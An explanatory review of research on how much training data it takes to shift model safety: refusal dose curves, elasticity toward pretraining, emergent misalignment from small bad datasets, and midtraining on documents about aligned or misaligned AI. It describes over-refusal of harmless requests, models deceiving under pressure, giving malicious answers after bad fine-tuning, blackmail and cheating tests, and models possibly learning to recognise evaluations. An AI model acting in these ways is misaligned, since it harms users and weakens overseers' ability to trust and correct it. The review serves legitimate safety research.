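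The measures probably explain much of it, because loss on a text can fall a lot without the model being able to recall the text exactly. Models are also more likely to recall text exactly if it has many copies, as Carlini and colleagues found, and such text has no single position in the run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did a lot of its memorizing early in training, which would make sense if much of the memorized text was boilerplate or had many copies. Copies can't be the whole explanation, though, because the even spread also appeared in a model trained on deduplicated data.

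For safety training, the loss-based results are more relevant, since a developer wants a general change in behavior rather than the recital of a particular refusal. The Pythia researchers also found some evidence that late text can change behavior. They took four models from late checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. All four became less likely to match occupations with the stereotypical pronoun, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched to favoring the opposite pronoun. The researchers did not make the same change early in training, so the result doesn't show that late text has more effect than early text.

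### Training order leaves a readable trace

A model's internal state can show when it learned something, even if its answers do not. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one group after another, then recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it processed questions about each person.

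The average activations for the six groups fell roughly on a line, in the order the model was trained on them. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the classifier's training data. When the researchers trained the model on one group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line.

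The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance, so the mixed training did not fully erase the trace of the original order. That trace is not purely a record of recency, because by then the model had seen all the groups equally recently. The experiment used invented names, and the model did not act on the trace unless the researchers trained it to report the order.

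Order did affect behavior in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). After the same fine-tuning on aligned text, models with different pretraining orders almost never produced misaligned text on their own, but they responded differently to prompts designed to draw it out.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's behavior depends on its earlier training as well as its most recent, because further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to the behavior it had after pretraining. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound is the tendency of a model to return to that distribution faster if alignment training moved it further away.

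Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits. A model with limited capacity that must compress several datasets does best by favoring the largest. From this they derive an approximate law for what happens when a small new dataset disturbs the model:

(size of dataset) × (change in the model's distance from that dataset) ≈ the same value for every dataset

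Two springs joined end to end behave the same way, because the same force acts on both and the stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the law predicts that a disturbance will move the model 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training or the learning rate. It can explain why size matters, but not how much of that effect would remain in a model trained on one dataset after another.

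Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then training earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training back toward the earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

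The rebound experiment is closer to what a developer would worry about. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and to a lower level before leveling off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

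Ji and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the greater distance from the pretraining distribution. Yet their law seems to predict a slower fall, since a larger alignment dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. The second round of training deliberately taught unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would cause the same return. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, or establish how much data is needed for it to appear.

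If the law holds, it is a reason to put safety text in pretraining. The text would then be part of the larger dataset, and later training would move the model away from it less. Ji and colleagues did not test this, and the text would still need to make up enough of pretraining to affect the behavior the model returns to.

A model can return to its old behavior and still retain some of what it learned in between. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model toward a behavior, then reversed the training until its behavior score returned to the starting level. The probabilities that the model assigned to the first round's text still depended on how long that round had lasted, and models with a longer first round relearned the behavior faster. A pull toward pretraining alone cannot explain these differences, because all the models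 had the same pretraining. Two models with equally low refusal rates may therefore need very different amounts of new safety training to recover.

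## How many fine-tuning examples it takes to change refusals and honesty

Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute, so researchers can train many copies of a model that differ only in the number of safety examples. The resulting dose curves, which show how behavior changes with the number of examples, are clearest for refusals. The curves for harmful training data vary much more between experiments, and very few exist for honesty training.

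### The first few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used a design that later studies followed. They added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions with answers, then fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on the mixture for four epochs. The safety examples started as questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. Another model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

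Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training mixture). Scores on general benchmarks did not drop. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions.

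Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the effect of small numbers of safety examples in more detail. They drew safety examples from the same collection, mixed them with 20,000 general examples, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for three epochs. The table gives averages over repeated random draws. The attack success rate was measured on harmful prompts modified to get past refusals, and the last column is calculated from the one before it.

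| Safety examples | Percentage of all examples | Harm score (0–4) | Attack success rate | Drop per 10 examples added, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 50.7% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% | 2.4 |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27.4% | 2.3 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14.4% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 8.7% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7.1% | 0.03 |

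With the fewest safety examples, only about one batch in three or four contained any, yet the attack success rate still fell by about 7 points. The rate fell most steeply between 50 and 150 examples. Doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by less than 2 points.

Pham and colleagues also compared types of examples by adding 50 of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. The other types included safe answers to harmful instructions and needless refusals of safe ones. With 150 refusals spread evenly over categories of harm, the attack success rate was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for a random draw of the same size. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 6.3% and 7.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Careful selection therefore helps most when a developer can use only a few examples.

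### Why the gains come early and then stop

A few hundred examples may be plenty if fine-tuning only has to connect what a pretrained model already knows about harm to a refusal. The loss function then limits what further examples can add. Suppose the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of p. Before converting its outputs to probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to this token's score is:

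∂(−log p)/∂(score) = p − 1

The example pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. One more refusal therefore hardly changes a model that is already very likely to refuse that kind of request.

The slower start in the table may occur because a reply usually changes only when a refusal becomes more probable than a compliant opening. The first 50 examples could raise the probability of refusing on many prompts while changing the reply on only a few.

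### The rising cost in over-refusal

Over-refusal keeps growing as the safety gains level off. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of them. Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal rose as they added safety examples.

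Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few harmless requests that look unsafe, paired with helpful answers. If nearly every training prompt that contains "kill" comes with a refusal, a model that refuses because of the word fits the data about as well as one that refuses because of the intent, and adding more examples of the same sort doesn't change that.

The wording of the refusals also affects how fast refusals of harmless requests increase as safety examples are added. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safety reply into a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples plus safety examples in one of three versions: the refusal alone, the rationale alone, or both. The table shows how often the models complied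 with harmless requests that sound harmful as the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048.

| Model | Refusal alone | Refusal and rationale | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

These rates are low partly because the judge counted even a helpful answer as a refusal if it came with a disclaimer or an ethical warning. With 256 examples, the models already complied with at most 6% of harmful requests on both direct tests, so another 1,792 examples had little room to improve the results. Models trained on rationales alone were slightly less safe. With 256 examples, they complied with 3–6% of requests in one of the harmful sets, compared with 0–3% for the other versions. With 512 examples,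 the rate reached 11% for Gemma and 12% for Mistral before falling again with more examples.

Further experiments on Llama suggest that repeating the same opening causes much of the drop in compliance with harmless requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, compliance fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the original refusals with 15 differently worded ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%. In the biography experiments, varied wording also helped models use what they had learned.

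About 50 training examples were enough to make a model refuse more harmless requests containing a particular word. When Kim and Kim added refusals only to the roughly 51 training replies whose prompts contained "shoot," compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with those requests stayed at 88–90% when they added the refusals to replies for one of four other words instead. Doing the same for "kill" had a smaller effect, lowering compliance from 82% to 76%.

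### How much bad data causes emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, including in areas the training data didn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praise for Nazis. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

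In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI with insecure code and with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples in each dataset. They tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money fast, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

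Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 fine-tuning examples and varied the proportion that were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or about 1,500 examples. With code, mild misalignment appeared only when 75% was insecure, or about 4,500 examples. They warn against treating these counts as lower bounds.

The model's internal activations changed at a much lower share of bad examples than its behavior did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into directions that often match recognizable concepts. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona," responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them behave better. When 5% of the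 examples were bad, this direction was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

The persona could also explain why the effect is broad. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters. Acting like a malicious one makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also brings other bad behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

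These thresholds depend heavily on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat instead of secure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code. A developer who used only the usual questions would conclude that dilution had solved the problem and miss the misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code.

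Low rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that models fine-tuned on benign datasets gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time on one common version of the test. A rate of a few percent after training on a small amount of bad data may therefore reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the bad data. Conversely, a weak effect from a very small dataset may only mean that there was too little data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples for this reason.

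### Reversal with about a hundred good examples

Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o took few examples to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps of four secure examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. They report this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four is 140. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead left a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

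The good examples amounted to about 2% of the bad ones. So few may have been enough because they only had to restore behavior that GPT-4o already had, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had to teach base models to refuse. This fits what Ji and colleagues found, that fine-tuned models tend to return to earlier behavior, though here the model returned to its state after post-training, not after pretraining alone.

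After 180 steps, some bad behaviors on a wider set of tests had still not returned to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the general misbehavior while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code in place.

Dubiński and colleagues continued the good training for much longer, with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared on the usual questions but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, with the Python instruction. The extra training had still removed most of the misaligned answers on both tests.

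### Whether 1% bad data makes a model dishonest

The most striking case of a few examples changing a model's behavior involves honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to general instruction data and measured honesty with MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. In one scenario, the model has information about harmful substances in a product, and a customer asks it whether the product is healthy.

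Hu and colleagues report that 1% bad data lowers honesty by more than 20%, but this holds for only one of their two models. Compared with the original models, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by about 8%. These are relative declines, not percentage points. The size of the decline also depends heavily on the baseline. With 2% bad data, they report a decline of 10% from the original model but around 40% from a control model fine-tuned only on the general data.

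Their second test, DeceptionBench, looks for cases in which a model reasons correctly and then gives a deceptive answer. It does not give a clean dose curve:

| Bad examples, relative to general data | Llama 3.1 8B: deception rate | Qwen2.5-7B: deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% (control) | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | – | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
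| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | – |
| 50% | 26.7% | – |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad data to become clearly more deceptive and Qwen only 2%. The evidence for both thresholds is weak. Llama's results are too erratic to support one, since its deception rate fell back at 50% bad data to slightly below that of the original model. The percentages imply about 180 scored answers per model, so Qwen's increase from the control to the 2% mixture is about seven more deceptive answers. Qwen's steady rise at higher percentages of bad data is more convincing than any single increase.

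### Few experiments vary the amount of honesty training

Much less is known about how many examples it takes to make a model more honest than about how many it takes to make it refuse. The largest set of measurements across training-set sizes comes from Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. It covers only one part of honesty, whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They trained small additions to frozen models to output a confidence score before answering a factual question. The training labels recorded how often the model answered each question correctly.

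The score measures how well the model's confidence separates questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.4 with 1,000 labeled questions and 86.2 with more than 560,000. A second method reached 84.4 with 1,000 labels and 86.5 with all of them. But it first trained the model on all the questions, using how often the model agreed with itself across 20 sampled answers, so the 1,000 labels were a small part of its training. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence could still lie when it had a reason to.

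Three smaller experiments bear on the question:

- *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) restores a model's honesty about the limits of its knowledge after fine-tuning has damaged it. The gains leveled off at about 128 examples, but the method adjusts selected neurons, so the number may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.
- *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit when their previous answer was false, and tests whether they then reveal hidden objectives. Adding an equal amount of general data did not weaken the effect, even though it halved the share of honesty data. Reversing 10% of the admissions did weaken it.
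- *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries to make Chinese models answer honestly on censored topics. It compares datasets, epochs and learning rates, and the best setup used a single epoch. General instruction data worked well in its original form but had almost no effect when DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had rewritten the answers.

The last two experiments suggest that the accuracy and source of honesty examples can matter more than their share of the data. Pham and colleagues provide a curve for refusals, but none of these experiments provides a similar curve showing how often a model lies as the number of honesty examples rises.

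### Whether a threshold carries over to another model

The refusal curve seems to have a similar general shape across models, but the number of examples needed varies. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in all three of their models, though they did not test whether larger models need more safety examples. When Pham and colleagues added 100 random safety examples, the harm score was 0.72 for Mistral but 1.80 for Llama 3. Llama 2 needed about 350 examples to reach 0.75.

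Earlier training probably explains part of the difference. The version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions scored 0.83 with the same 100 examples, less than half the base version's score. A developer who starts from such a model may need fewer refusal examples than with a base model.

The threshold could also depend on how much other data is in the mixture. Bianchi and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both kept the general data at 20,000 examples, so the number of refusals and their share rose together. If the number matters, 500 might be enough in a mixture of any size, but if the share matters, a mixture of 2 million examples would need about 50,000 refusals. *Spilling the Beans* offers some evidence that the number matters, but only for honesty and at one ratio.

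All the refusal curves show how models behave immediately after fine-tuning. Five hundred examples may be enough to make a model refuse but too few to keep it refusing after further training, and none of the three refusal studies tested this.

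## Adding text about aligned or misaligned AI to pretraining

Fine-tuning examples show a model the replies a developer wants. A developer can also intervene earlier, in pretraining, by changing what the model learns about AI systems before it works as an assistant.

### How text about AI could shape an AI

If a prompt says "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a decision, a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do. It bases this prediction on what its training data contained about AI, including news reports, research papers about models that cheat, and films such as *The Terminator*. If much of this material shows AIs deceiving people or resisting shutdown, the model is more likely to predict deception. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because text about misaligned AI would help cause misalignment.

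Tice and colleagues call the model's starting tendency its alignment prior. They define it as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular character to play. A simple way to picture this is as a weighted average over the kinds of AI character the model knows about:

P(misaligned action) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(misaligned action | character)

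Suppose a model can play only two characters, one that picks the misaligned action in 85% of scenarios and one that picks it in 5%. If the prompt makes both equally likely, the model picks the misaligned action 45% of the time. If extra text about well-behaved AIs cuts the first character's probability from 50% to 5%, the rate falls to 9%. The characters are hypothetical, but Tice and colleagues measured a drop of the same size.

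Post-training can also change the weights set in pretraining, and skeptics expect it to matter more. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes pretraining as a minority influence on a model's alignment. It gives the example of Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be and very little like a science fiction robot. The two sides could both be right about base models and still disagree about how much of pretraining's effect remains after post-training.

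### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be familiar with the format of the test. There were four main conditions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
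- **Filtered:** the same data without most of the text about AI.
- **Misaligned documents:** the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action.
- **Aligned documents:** the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes the aligned action.

The filter removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000," "OpenAI" or "RLHF." Vaguer words such as "robot" counted only alongside a negative word such as "deceives." Tice and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the filtered model had little text about AI, good or bad. They filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining text, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion.

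Each set of synthetic documents made up roughly 1% of the tokens in both stages. The documents took forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. Each described an AI in a situation like one of the test scenarios, the action it chose, and its reasons for rejecting the alternative. A document about an aligned AI could therefore discuss deception at length before the AI decided against it.

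The table gives the misalignment rates. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on the article questions but not the textbook questions. The last column is for models that had also been post-trained and were given a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Condition | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
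|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding aligned documents helped far more than removing text about AI. Doing both lowered the base model's rate a little further, to 4%, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after post-training. O'Brien, a co-author, later said this was why the paper does not make filtering a central recommendation.

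Post-training followed the Olmo 3 recipe, with about 2.15 million example conversations and then DPO. About 5% of the conversations were safety examples, which did not target the behaviors in the test, such as power seeking. After post-training, without a system prompt, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 34.9% of the time and the model trained with aligned documents did so 13.2% of the time. The gap between the two shrank from 36 percentage points before post-training to 22 afterward, so much of the effect remained.

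### Throughout training or only near the end

To test placement, Tice and colleagues trained other models with the documents only in midtraining or only in the short extra phase after it. They describe this extra phase as the last 1% of base-model training, though it is closer to 0.2%. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions, and its last column gives the rates without a system prompt.

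| Synthetic documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned, final window only | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% |
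| Misaligned, final window only | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In base models, text added later in training had a larger effect, whether it described aligned or misaligned AI. Adding aligned text throughout training seemed the weakest of the three options in the base models, but that model had the lowest misalignment rate after post-training, so a developer who tested only the base models would have ranked the options wrongly. Its misalignment rate rose by 4 points during post-training, while the rates of the other two rose by 18 and 14 points.

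The advantage of adding text throughout training rather than in the final window is doubtful, though. The difference is only 2 points, and the two models' standard errors across the eight question formats are 1.5 and 0.7 points. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the models scored 9.3% and 9.4%. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on filtered data without a system prompt, the model given text in the final window did better, at 11.9% against 15.6% for the model given text throughout. Adding text throughout training therefore used eleven times as many synthetic tokens with little or no detectable benefit on this test.

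The comparison between midtraining and the final window is more informative because both used the same number of synthetic tokens. The final window gave the lower rate after post-training on both filtered and unfiltered data. A falling learning rate can weaken the effect of text at the very end of training, but the final window restarted the learning rate at its midtraining peak before lowering it to zero, so the average learning rate for the documents was about the same in both versions. However, the final window packed the documents into about 240 steps, while midtraining spread them over about 12,000. The experiment can't show whether the better result came from that concentration or from the later position.

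Even 500 million tokens may be more than a developer needs. Tice and colleagues tested the models during midtraining and found that most reached their final base rate early in the stage. They did not vary the share of synthetic text, so we can't plot its effect by amount, as we can for refusals.

### The misaligned documents that seemed to help

The model given misaligned documents throughout training had a lower misalignment rate (26.9%) than the model given no synthetic documents (34.9%), and it also did better than the filtered model. This is the most surprising result, because if models simply copied the AIs in their training data, this model should have been the worst of the four.

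Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which toxic pretraining text made toxicity easier to train out of models, since a model has to recognize bad behavior to avoid it. That could explain why the filtered model gained so little from post-training, but not why misaligned documents placed late left models about 10 points worse than the baseline. Those models had also learned what misaligned behavior looks like.

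This model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the setup and have no explanation for the drop.

The result may be due to chance, because each condition was trained only once, at about 20,000 GPU hours per run, and the published error bars cover only variation in how the questions were worded. Tice and colleagues cite research that found training to be fairly stable from run to run, but differences of several points between single runs are still weak evidence, including the small gaps in the placement test. The 22-point gap between the aligned and unfiltered models is much harder to attribute to chance, particularly because aligned documents lowered the rate in all six models trained on them.

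### Further fine-tuning and general ability

Tice and colleagues reported in a December 2025 draft that, after benign fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents returned to their base misalignment rates. The filtered and aligned models stayed as they were or improved. This looked like elasticity, the tendency of models to return to the behavior they had after pretraining, in a form that benefits the developer.

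A longer run, with 728 million tokens of similar data, did not reproduce this result. All the models roughly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. In the forum discussion of the draft, Tice and colleagues wrote that they now believed they had been "mostly reading tea leaves." The newer result is still good news for developers, because the aligned model's low rate lasted. But the unfiltered model kept its rate too, so the experiment is not evidence that aligned documents make a model more resistant to harmless fine-tuning.

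The aligned documents gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, which are standard ways to cause emergent misalignment. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

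One possible reason is that bad advice brings out a character other than the one in the documents. The internal directions that Wang et al. and Vetter et al. linked to emergent misalignment respond to villains and morally questionable speakers, who are mostly human. Thousands of documents about well-behaved AIs might make the "AI assistant" character more trustworthy without changing those other characters.

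Models trained with the added documents had modestly lower general ability, though the losses varied by subject. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 49% after post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout scored 45%, and the two with documents added late in training scored 47%. On easy science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74% with documents throughout training. When the same documents were added to filtered data, that score hardly dropped, but the score on grade-school math fell from 35% to 24%. Because the losses appeared in different subjects, they probably reflect differences between training runs more than a specific harm from the documents.

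### How much the test questions explain

The misaligned option in these two-option questions is usually easy to recognize. GPT-5.2, a far more capable OpenAI model, picked it less than 1% of the time with an ordinary assistant prompt and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the labels make sense, but it also means a model can do well by recognizing which answer a good AI should give. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't handle the long tasks with tools that would reveal more.

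A more serious concern is that the documents were based on the test's own questions. The aligned documents worked just as well on the textbook questions, which were meant to rule out simple matching. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on the same themes of deception, shutdown and power, so the textbook questions only show that the effect extends to new questions of a similar kind.

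Tice and colleagues also tried text that was less like the test. They added two collections of stories to midtraining, one with friendly AI companions written into classic novels and one about a virtuous character with a newly invented name. The stories worked much worse than the scenario documents, although the first collection had 881 million tokens, more than the scenario documents in midtraining. Tice and colleagues say the main cause may be that the scenario documents were more similar to the test. They also suggest that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, so each token carries less information about how an AI should behave. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

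Personality tests also showed a narrow effect. In base models, the aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

Other models also reached low rates on this test without such documents. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model picked the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without a system prompt, the same as the model with aligned documents in the final window. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, picked it 7.7% of the time with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, slightly less often than any of the models with aligned documents in unfiltered data. These comparisons aren't controlled, and Olmo 3 had more than ten times as much pretraining text. It remains unclear whether the documents would add much to a model with better pretraining and full post-training.

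### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI ran a test closer to this situation in March 2026, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, trained a second on 340 million tokens of the misaligned ones, and used neither set for a third. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on math, coding and reasoning questions.

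The researchers left safety data out of this post-training to isolate the effect of the documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the documents would combine with safety training.

The results depended on how closely each test resembled the documents:

- **The original two-option questions:** The three models came out in the expected order, with the aligned documents best and the misaligned ones worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.
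- **Chat tests:** Seven tests covered matters such as deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior, and blackmail. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five of them. The aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the misaligned ones did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.
- **Agentic tests:** These gave the models chances to break rules covertly or to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Averaged over the tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents scored best on two of the tests and worst on another.

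On the chat tests, both sets of documents left the model at least as aligned as the copy trained on neither, and much more aligned on two of the tests. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment might make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior more readily during RL. This would fit the puzzling result that the smaller model did better when misaligned documents were included throughout training, but it is still a guess. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents make models better at noticing when they are being tested.

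On most tests, more RL improved alignment more than the choice of documents did, which supports the skeptics' view that later training stages matter more. OpenAI treats the findings as preliminary. It tested one kind of document at one dose, without mixing in ordinary text, and it notes that 340 million tokens may be too few or that the effects of text added earlier in pretraining might last longer. The placement results give some support to that last possibility, since the effect of aligned text shrank least in post-training when the text appeared throughout training, but nobody has repeated that comparison at this scale with RL.

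Geodesic Research, the Cambridge group behind the original study, has since said that the method is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through the post-training that leading companies use. The group is also switching from full pretraining runs to midtraining, because it can then start from larger open models and because companies told the group that midtraining is easier to adopt. These reasons are practical, so the switch doesn't answer the question about early text.

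### A few conflicting examples after midtraining

Later work has looked for when midtraining on documents about AI stops working. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional job in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. The dispatchers follow a charter that shares out the work fairly in one set of documents and pick the cheapest crew in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which to follow.

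On new assignments where the two approaches conflicted, the model's choices depended on which documents it had seen in midtraining. After 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the same amount of text about cheap crews instead, it picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These results demonstrate the basic hypothesis more cleanly than the two-option questions do, because the world was invented and the model had to apply the documents to a different kind of task.

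A small share of conflicting examples undid much of the effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse replacement had a weaker but still large effect, cutting choices of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The charter models trained with and without the 164 conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who tested them only by asking questions would have missed the change.

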